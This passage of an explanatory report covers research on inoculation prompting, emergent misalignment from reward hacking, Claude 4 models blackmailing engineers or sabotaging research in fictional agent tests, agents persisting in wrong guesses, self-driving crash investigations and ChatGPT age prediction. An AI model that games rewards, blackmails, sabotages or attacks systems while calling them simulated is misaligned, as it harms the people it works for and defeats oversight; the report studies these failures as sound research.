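Varied examples can narrow what triggers a behaviour, as randomly placed coins did in CoinRun. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) paired a set of clean examples, 5% of the data, with neutral prompts instead of the instruction. This reduced the unwanted behaviour on average across six experiments, and a variety of neutral prompts reduced it further than a single one. In one experiment, about poetic style, the single neutral prompt made the unwanted behaviour worse.

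### On-policy data and reasoning traces

Two other changes reduced the effect of inoculation triggers. The first was to train a model on its own answers (on-policy data) instead of another model's. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. After training on another model's answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's responses to unrelated questions were misaligned when the researchers repeated the exact instruction. Training on its own answers reduced the figure to 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions then had no observed effect.

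A model's own answers already reflect how it responds to the instruction, so training on them may require less change. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

The second change was to add reasoning traces, the text in which a model works towards an answer, to the training data. A trace can include an innocent reason for a wrong answer, such as that the user asked for one. With full traces, misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 under the exact instruction fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. But it also fell, to 6.3%, when the researchers trained on the same answers without the reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the reasoning, possibly the format of the answers.

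All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, on small, artificial sets of examples. Developers also train their main models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out its own answers and receives rewards, but none of these experiments used it. The percentages show that a cue can control bad behaviour, but they don't measure how often this happens in released systems.

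### Evidence from production-style training

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), which studied models that had learned to exploit flaws in how tasks were scored, known as reward hacking, in the company's own coding environments. Dubiński and colleagues report that the models also became misaligned in other ways. They report that safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models acted as agents.

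MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in this setting. Dubiński and colleagues think the method may have worked better there partly because the training used the model's own answers and included its reasoning. The tests also left out the inoculation instruction, so they did not measure how strongly it might act as a trigger.

Attempts to reproduce the underlying effect have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. The models often learned reward hacking but did not consistently develop broader misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports hacking without the more serious behaviour.

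Where misalignment appeared, its rate depended heavily on the test. One copy of the model Olmo-7B gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of general chat questions but misbehaved in 65% of trials of the Frame Colleague test. A second copy, trained with a different random seed, misbehaved in 39% of those trials. Reward hacking may not explain all of this, because the same model also drifted slightly towards misalignment when the researchers trained it with the scoring flaws removed.

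Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a related gap in the training of its Claude 4 models, released in 2025. In fictional scenarios where they acted as agents, these models sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of conversations without software tools. The researchers concluded that this training hadn't carried over to agent tasks, where the models fell back on patterns from the text they were first trained on, including stories about badly behaved AI systems.

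Claude Sonnet 4 also relied on a name as a cue. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable, but the model's safety training had taught it how Claude should behave. It still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, so the name explained only part of the problem.

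In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a search tool called SURF and found that released models can also pick up accidental cues unrelated to misalignment.

Anthropic first tried training on scenarios like the ones in the test. Examples in which the model behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples in which it also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. But training so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received some of this training, almost never used blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

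Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas of their own, matched the best results on the original test and did better on a broader assessment. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour in agent tasks, even though the tools were of no use for the user's request. The reason may be that the absence of tools no longer distinguished the conversations in which the model had learned to behave safely.

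## Why can an early wrong guess persist as evidence builds up against it?

After a misleading cue at the start of a long task, language-model agents sometimes keep acting on their wrong first guess even though later observations could correct it. One possible reason is that a model trained to predict other people's actions treats its own actions as evidence about its context. Researchers have proved that this error occurs in a simplified setting, but its role in today's agents is much less certain.

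### How a belief should change

Suppose a language model handles locked accounts for a company and has to determine whether a customer forgot a password or an intruder broke in. It starts by giving a forgotten password a 90% probability, or odds of 9 to 1. Each message that follows is three times as likely after a break-in as after a forgotten password, so each one divides the odds by 3. Two messages bring the probability down to 50% and four bring it down to 10%, so the wrong first guess only delays the right answer.

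In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that a language model does something equivalent to this arithmetic when it picks up a task from examples in a prompt, although it has no component that does the arithmetic itself. For instance, after two sentences giving the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi, GPT-3 completed "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

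Their explanation starts from the training text. Each document has a hidden concept, such as the usual form of a short biography, which governs what is likely to come next. To predict the next word, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far, and examples in a prompt set off the same inference:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts. With more examples, the probability concentrates on the concept they share, and the prediction approaches the best possible one.

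The proof assumes that the model matches the statistics of its training text exactly, and that this text comes from a mixture of simple random processes called hidden Markov models. The prompt's concept must be one of those in the training text. The prompt is also odd compared with that text, because real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so each example must carry enough information about the concept to outweigh this oddity.

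In one experiment, small networks were trained on artificial documents built from five concepts. Their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but they failed on concepts missing from the training documents. Likewise, an agent may have no correct guess to move towards if its training never covered the kind of situation it is in.

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), later work reached similar results from weaker assumptions. But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that real language models violate the martingale property, which a correct Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. The Bayesian theory is therefore at best an approximation of how these models behave.

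### How a model's own action becomes false evidence

In Xie and colleagues' setting, someone else supplies the examples. An agent's history also contains its own actions, and *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple game to show that these actions need different treatment from the rest of the history.

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of these games, which show the box that the expert opened and its contents, but not what the expert knew. In the records, the opened box always contains the prize.

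When the model plays the game itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. Its history is now identical to that of an expert who opened the same box, so it predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, although the true chance is still 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The mistake is to confuse observing a value with setting it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler. If people water their lawns more in some seasons than in others, finding a sprinkler on is a clue to the time of year, but turning it on yourself gives you no such clue. Researchers write do(a) for an action *a* that someone sets in this way.

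If a model treats its own action as an observation, its belief after seeing the result *o* is:

p(context | a, o) ∝ p(context) × p(a | context) × p(o | context, a)

The correct belief is:

p(context | do(a), o) ∝ p(context) × p(o | context, a)

The sign ∝ means the values still need scaling to add up to 1. The correct formula leaves out p(a | context), how often experts take the action in that context, but keeps the action's outcome. A system can therefore learn from the effects of its actions but not from having chosen them.

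In the locked-account case, suppose both causes are equally likely. The human staff in the training transcripts could see the cause on a screen that the transcripts omit. They sent a password reset link in 90% of cases when the customer had forgotten the password and in 10% when there had been a break-in. The model does not have the screen's information, so it sends a link half the time. If it then treats its own choice as evidence of the cause, the probability it assigns to a forgotten password rises from 50% to 90% before the customer has replied. At 90%, the model sends a second link 82% of the time, which would raise the probability to about 99% (odds of 81 to 1).

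This false evidence can outweigh real evidence. Suppose there was a break-in, and the customer answers each link with a reply that is three times as likely after a break-in as after a forgotten password. The table gives the probability of a forgotten password at each step, assuming that staff chose their actions based only on the cause.

| | Own links counted as evidence | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
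| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After the first link | 90% | 50% |
| After the first reply | 75% | 25% |
| After the second link | 96% | 25% |
| After the second reply | 90% | 10% |

Each link multiplies the odds of the wrong cause by 9, and each reply divides them by only 3, so the model grows more confident in that cause for as long as it keeps sending links.

Ortega and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knew which was best chose it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In three runs of 20 rounds each, a model that counted its own choices as evidence settled on the best machine only once. In one run it played the same poor machine in 19 rounds, though the machine paid out only five times. Each choice of that machine multiplied the odds that it was the best by 6, while a round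 without a payout only divided them by 3. When the model left its own choices out of the calculation, it mostly played the best machine by the last ten rounds of all three runs.

### When the error disappears

The effect depends on a fact that the experts knew but the model cannot observe. If the cause of the lockout appeared in the conversation, both formulas would give the same answer. Highly informative observations would make the answers almost the same, because they quickly outweigh the false evidence. The danger is greatest when observations are ambiguous and the agent can't gather better ones.

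An agent's own action can also be real evidence if it changes the context. If opening a box determined where the prize went, the choice would reveal the prize's location. A system therefore needs an accurate model of what causes what before it can apply the right formula. Conventional controllers, such as the office robot's state estimator, avoid the error because they treat an action as a given input and don't calculate its probability.

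For models that learn by imitation, Ortega and colleagues proposed a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the model predicts what the expert would do, then takes its own action, which stays in the history. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals the action they would have taken, and the training penalises the model more heavily the less probability it had given that action. Because the actions in the history are the model's own, they carry no information about the hidden fact, and the model learns not to use them as evidence. The researchers proved that the model learns the correct formula if it is flexible enough and training runs to completion.

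The method needs an expert available at every step. With recordings alone, it fails as soon as the model's action differs from the recorded one, because the recording doesn't show what would have happened after the model's action. More recordings would not help, since the hidden fact is missing from all of them. Ortega and colleagues left this case as an open problem.

### Tests on trained models

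Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, produced the effect in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on games in which experts who knew the code opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions in the code never changed, but the other five varied from game to game, so the model could only guess them. It still predicted that its guesses would open the lock. Further training on the model's own games, with failures marked as such, reduced a measure of the gap between its predictions and the true chance of success from 1.39 to 0.18, where 0 means no gap.

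Developers also train today's assistants on their own outputs, for example through reinforcement learning, and this training may already have removed much of the effect. Douglas and colleagues proved that it does so in a simple formal case, but they left tests on full-scale language models to future work.

The closest test in larger models comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again, often with advice attributed to a second model. Sometimes Gemma could see its first answer, and sometimes the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see it and 32.5% when it couldn't. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer, and its confidence rose although it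 had no new information. In an easier task, when the researchers swapped in a wrong answer, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, so it was doing more than copying the answer it saw.

A model that counts its own answer as evidence would become more confident in this way, but this self-delusion does not explain how Gemma reacted to criticism. When the advice contradicted a hidden answer, Gemma's confidence fell about 2.6 times as far as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. When the answer was visible, it still fell 2.0 times as far as justified, after the researchers allowed for the boost from seeing the answer. A model can therefore hold on to an early guess too firmly when nobody questions it, yet lose too much confidence in it when somebody does.

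In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents in simulated households described in text. They collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored something it had just observed, and used yes-or-no questions to estimate the agent's beliefs at three points. Before acting, the agents did not lean towards either answer. After acting but before seeing the result, they strongly held an incorrect belief, and seeing the result barely changed it. The agents succeeded more often when the researchers added a true description of the surroundings.

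The timing fits self-delusion, because the belief appeared with the action, before any new evidence. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the agents expected a particular result and gave too little attention to the actual one. The researchers selected cases of failure, so the results don't show how common the pattern is.

### Other explanations for persistence

Ortega and colleagues proved that the inference error exists in their formal setting. It may also explain why wrong guesses persist in today's agents, but that is still a conjecture. If it does, persistence should be worst in tasks where the people who wrote the training text relied on information that the text leaves out. Neither Kumaran and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this prediction.

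Agents may instead be imitating their own earlier replies, regardless of what they believe. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that as the conversation history grows, models attend more to their previous replies, especially to words at matching positions. Periodically clearing most of the history raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight agent tasks from 54.4 to 68.9. Adding summaries of the deleted text did not raise the average further.

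*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also reports that models perform better with a shorter history, which contains fewer of their past mistakes. Asking them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Neither result rules out self-delusion, because a model can no longer mistake an action for evidence once that action is gone from the history.

Training may also reward persistence directly. If an agent earns a reward only for finishing its task, training may favour reasoning that avoids any conclusion that would require the agent to stop. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that reinforcement learning can lead models to give plausible justifications for the behaviour it rewarded, even when later instructions forbid that behaviour.

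Anthropic gave a related explanation after security tests in 2026 in which its models attacked real systems, sometimes while describing them as simulated. It blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, and suspected a "momentum effect" because reminders of the task's limits had less effect within a few turns. It also found biased reasoning in training transcripts, but this did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training did not directly reward it.

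An agent can persist in a wrong action even without a false belief. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a locked door. In three cases, it walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The researchers also interrupted its reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions to see which move it favoured. In the median case, its preference stopped changing about halfway through, so the remaining reasoning did not affect the move.

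## What happens when self-driving cars misread a situation?

Self-driving cars have held on to wrong guesses for too long, as language-model agents can. They have also caused harm by discarding good evidence too soon. The cars record what their sensors detected and what their software predicted, so investigators can trace a collision from cue to estimate to behaviour and find the step that failed.

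### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Carrier Management (2024) reported that she survived.

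Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to a wrong estimate of the impact's location. According to its analysis, which Cruise (2024) published in redacted form, the car's software estimates whether an impact was to the front, rear, left or right and chooses a response accordingly. The front bumper touched the woman first, but the software registered a side impact. It therefore selected an "outermost lane stop", which takes the car out of traffic, instead of an emergency stop.

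The error occurred because the object track, the software's running estimate of where an object is, did not match the woman's real position. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, adds that the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The software had also stopped classifying her consistently as a pedestrian about two seconds before the impact. Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did after the collision, because the software then treats everything that isn't a vehicle as a pedestrian.

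The software also got the car's position wrong. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where an outermost lane stop is supposed to end. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the location as a valid place to stop and moved the car again. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite the mistake about the collision.

The software did not correct its mistake when new evidence arrived. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds after the impact, a wheel started to slip because her body was resisting the car's motion. Two seconds later, a mismatch in wheel rotation put the car into a fault mode, and it stopped at 8.8 seconds without the software ever recognising that there was a person underneath.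 Koopman notes that without the fault, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. To do so, it had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she landed in its lane, but it sent the braking command only 0.25 seconds before the impact. Koopman argues that the car could physically have stopped in time, but only with an instant reaction or earlier caution. There was reason for caution 4.8 seconds before the impact, when the software's predictions for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way.

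Exponent's figures suggest that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the woman if it had reacted to the first collision, although Exponent itself doubted this. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Exponent put the braking time at 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, which left about 1.7 seconds to react. It estimated that a human driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, but a computer should need much less.

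According to both accounts, an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating. The Cruise car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. In Koopman's view, the car should have needed their approval to move, because it had recent data suggesting that another vehicle had struck a pedestrian whom the car then lost track of. This criticism applies to the car's rule for when to move as well as its estimate of what had happened. Staying put would have been the better choice even if a trapped person had seemed unlikely, because waiting in a traffic lane does little harm compared with dragging someone.

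Exponent found that the hardware and software had worked as designed, so the remedy was to change the design. Cruise says it updated the software to address the underlying issues and filed a voluntary recall in November 2023.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her as the car approached at about 44 mph.

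| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
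| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough, but the software could not work out where she was going. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions. It could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it usually predicted that she was stationary. If the new classification lasted a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane like a vehicle or bicycle, and neither prediction had her crossing the road.

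The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It did not strictly need to classify her correctly to brake for her, since her successive positions showed that she was moving across the lanes. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was about 243 feet away, and at its speed it needed roughly 140 feet to stop within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

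By the time the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before the impact, braking within those limits could no longer prevent it. The software was also designed to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would set off extreme manoeuvres, in effect accepting late emergency responses in exchange for fewer false ones.

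When the second was up, the car still could not avoid a collision within the limits. In that case, the software was not designed to brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. Instead, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber's system therefore failed in two places, its estimate of her path and its rule for emergencies. The NTSB, however, said the probable cause was that the operator was looking at a phone instead of the road, and it also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but this was off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

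Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Uber's software discarded earlier observations too readily, while Cruise's kept a wrong estimate. Making software slower or quicker to revise its estimates would not fix both faults. Uber's change suggests keeping the observations while letting their interpretation change, which is a better approach. The woman's position four seconds earlier was useful evidence whether the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian. Similarly, a record that the Nissan had just hit someone could have cast doubt on the Cruise car's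 finding of a side impact.

### Waymo's recalls of November 2026

Alphabet's driverless-car company, Waymo, filed two recalls on November 19, 2026. Each appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

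The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

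Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June for a similar fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives two possible causes. The software could fail to recognise a construction zone, or it could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Only the first is context misidentification, because a car that recognises the zone and enters it to avoid something else is following a bad rule. The report joins the two causes with "and/or", so it doesn't show how many incidents each one explains.

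CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes six cars in Phoenix that failed to recognise signs closing a ramp, and seven near San Francisco that drove between the cones marking a closure. Waymo began updating the software on June 16, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The incidents in October and November show that the update did not cover every kind of closure.

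The hand-signal recall followed a crash on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* recounts the crash from Waymo's filing. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

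Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's report of what appears to be the same crash, in Austin, Texas. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph, and nobody reported an injury. The other driver had entered the intersection at an officer's direction, while the Waymo car was no longer following a police instruction.

The Waymo car at first read the situation correctly and responded correctly. It then mistakenly returned to normal driving while the order to stop was still in force. Waymo began rolling out a software update for the problem in mid-September and finished on November 6.

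NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The signal was probably still visible, so a blocked view is unlikely to be the whole explanation. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the recall remedy worked, because most of the reported violations came after it.

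On November 20, two weeks after the hand-signal update was complete, an officer in Phoenix strung police tape in front of a stopped Waymo. By the company's account in Fox 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, the tape came loose and fell, and the car inched forward. The road was still closed, but the tape no longer marked the closure. The car stopped when the officer stepped in front of it and signalled.

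### Why police hand signals are hard to interpret

A stop sign stays in view as a car approaches, and engineers can put it on the car's map. But an officer's hand signal may last only a second or two, and it still applies until the officer gives another one. An intersection where an officer has just told a car to wait can look identical to one where the car is free to go, so software that relies only on the current scene will treat them the same way and get one wrong.

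Besides remembering the signal, the software has to interpret the officer's disappearance. Suppose it calculates a 95% probability, or odds of 19 to 1, that the order to stop still applies, and then a lorry blocks the view. The officer would be out of sight whether or not the order still applied, so the probability should stay at 95%. Now suppose the software ignores the lorry and assumes a 98% chance of seeing the officer if they are still directing traffic. Not seeing the officer then multiplies the odds by 0.02, and the probability falls to about 28%. These figures are invented, but they show how a car could remember an instruction correctly and still abandon it too soon.

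A police officer's signal to stop may contradict a green light, which almost always means that a car may go. Software that weights each cue by its usual reliability could follow the light instead of the officer. It needs to treat the officer's signal as cancelling the light, however rarely this happens.

Not everyone who waves at a car has the authority to direct traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. A gesture may also be meant for someone else. In Austin, several officers were directing traffic at the same intersection, and a signal for one driver to go did not give other drivers permission.

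In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across a freeway to hold back the vehicles behind them. Officers don't gesture, and no sign forbids passing, so drivers have to infer the instruction from how the police are driving. Hogan recalls being confused by a traffic break at first but slowing down anyway. On November 6, a Waymo tried to pass one near San Francisco until officers blocked its path with their vehicles, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

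A car can't wait whenever it is unsure, because a stopped car can also cause problems, as Waymo's stopped cars did during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. The car has to recognise both when an instruction begins and when it ends.

### What the cases have in common and what they can't show

The cars usually had the information they needed before they made the mistake. Cruise's car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, and its camera had captured the Nissan hitting her. Uber's car had detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Waymo's car had already obeyed the officer. In each case, the software lost or disregarded this information before making the decision that depended on it, so better sensors alone might not have prevented the errors. The closed-lane incidents may be different, because some of those cars apparently never recognised the closure.

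These cases do not show how often self-driving cars misread a situation. They came to light because something went wrong, and investigators had no reason to examine the journeys on which similar software handled a similar situation correctly. Calculating an error rate for closed lanes, for example, would require the number of closures Waymo's cars encountered as well as the eleven incidents in the recall. Cruise reported that the San Francisco collision was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. With only one injury, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000.

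Errors that cause visible harm are also more likely to be reported. If a car mistakes a frontal collision with a plastic bin for a side impact and pulls over, probably nobody will investigate. According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure covers crashes from every cause and would not include any of the eleven closed-lane incidents, because none led to a collision.

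## What goes wrong when a chat service guesses who is asking or what they need?

Chat services guess a user's age, the difficulty of a question, and the intent or need behind a request. When a guess is wrong, the only sign may be a different answer, whereas a collision leaves evidence that investigators can examine. Users seldom see the answer they would otherwise have received, so they may not know that the service made a guess.

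### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system considers how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and the age the owner gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. If the system estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, and material that promotes extreme dieting. It applies the same restrictions when the system is unsure or has too little information.

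None of these cues measures age directly. A nurse on a night shift and a teenager who can't sleep may both use ChatGPT at 2 a.m., and a teacher may ask about the same homework as a pupil. A new account provides especially little evidence, so restricting users whose age is uncertain is likely to affect adults who have just signed up.

The age estimate can override the date of birth a user gave, and it can change. OpenAI may move an account to the teenage version after months on the adult one, and it then emails the owner and prompts them to verify their age. Adults do this by sending a live selfie or a government identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI then stops predicting the age of that account, so the adult won't be misclassified again, but a child who later uses the account will get the adult version.

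### How often the age estimate is wrong

Soon after the launch, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that more than a few adult subscribers were getting the teenage restrictions. These were individual complaints, so we can't calculate an error rate from them.

The system has also at times made the opposite error, classifying about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate about 12 million of them would get the adult version. The Decoder gave no rate for adults classified as minors, and OpenAI has worked on the system since.

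Even a fairly accurate system for identifying minors can restrict many adults. For example, if 100 of a service's 1,000 users are minors, and the system restricts 90% of minors and 5% of adults, it restricts 90 minors and 45 adults. A third of the people it restricts are therefore adults.

Restricting users when in doubt catches more minors but also more adults. Suppose a lower threshold caught 97 of the 100 minors and 135 of the 900 adults. It would protect seven more minors, but 90 more adults would lose access to some content, and adults would make up 58% of the restricted group. The change is worthwhile only if leaving a minor unprotected is at least 13 times as bad as restricting an adult. At ChatGPT's scale of roughly a billion weekly users, each percentage point added to the false-positive rate would wrongly restrict about nine million adults.

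ChatGPT's guess about a user's age began to matter more on August 18, 2026, when OpenAI launched a version with more features and restrictions for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users are placed in this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The teen version includes a study mode that guides pupils through a problem, reminders to take breaks, and alerts to parents who have linked their account to their child's.

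*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested whether ChatGPT would notice teenagers who had signed up as adults. Testers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, in more than 160 conversations. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, both during and after school hours, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT moved none of the accounts to the teenage version and never asked the testers to verify their age.

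ChatGPT's replies took account of what the testers had written. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes one reply that explained how much people's development varies at 13. The language model had used the stated age, but the separate system that controls the restrictions had not acted on it. As in several of the driving cases, the information was available but did not affect the decision that depended on it.

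OpenAI has some reason not to switch an account after one sentence, since the user might be quoting someone or writing a story. But repeated statements and days of conversation about middle school should at least have created doubt, and OpenAI's own rule is to restrict users when in doubt. The accounts might still have switched after more than a week, and there were too few of them to estimate an error rate. Infobae's *OpenAI restringirá lo que ChatGPT responde a adolescentes sobre armas* (2026) reported on October 30, after the tests, that OpenAI had strengthened age prediction.

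### The dispute over restricting users when in doubt

Before the launch, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. The case for this is that mistaking a teenager for an adult can do more harm than the reverse. An adult with teenage restrictions can still use ChatGPT for most purposes and can have the restrictions lifted, whereas a teenager harmed by a conversation about self-harm may not recover. Minors who get the adult version also have little reason to report the mistake, so the service can't rely on them to correct it.

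Adults misidentified as children must either accept a version meant for children or correct the mistake by showing their face or identity document to a company they didn't choose. One user quoted by TechRadar threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Others suspected that the system was a step towards identity checks for everyone.

OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or document, and that Persona deletes them within seven days. It does receive the user's date of birth or estimated age. These limits reduce the privacy risk, but adults still have to trust both companies with their data. According to OpenAI's help page, verification isn't available to every account, but adults can verify at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version.

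Common Sense Media makes the opposite objection, that the system protects too few teenagers. It rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for children and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off the service until it is safer. OpenAI had compared keeping teenagers from AI to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until they turned 18 in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026).

Fowler, who took part in the project, wants OpenAI either to identify teenagers much faster or to require stronger age checks before giving anyone access. Stronger checks would catch many of the minors whom the estimate misses, but far more adults would have to provide identity data. In the first invented example, only the 45 restricted adults have a reason to verify their age, whereas a check at sign-up would require all 900 to do so. People who object to the present system on privacy grounds should like stronger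 checks even less, while people who care most about missed minors may think the extra data collection is justified.

The companies and their critics could settle part of this dispute with better figures on how often the system wrongly restricts adults. The privacy objection would concern few people if the rate were one adult in 1,000, but at one in ten, OpenAI would in effect be asking a large share of its adult users to prove their age.

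### How a router judges difficulty

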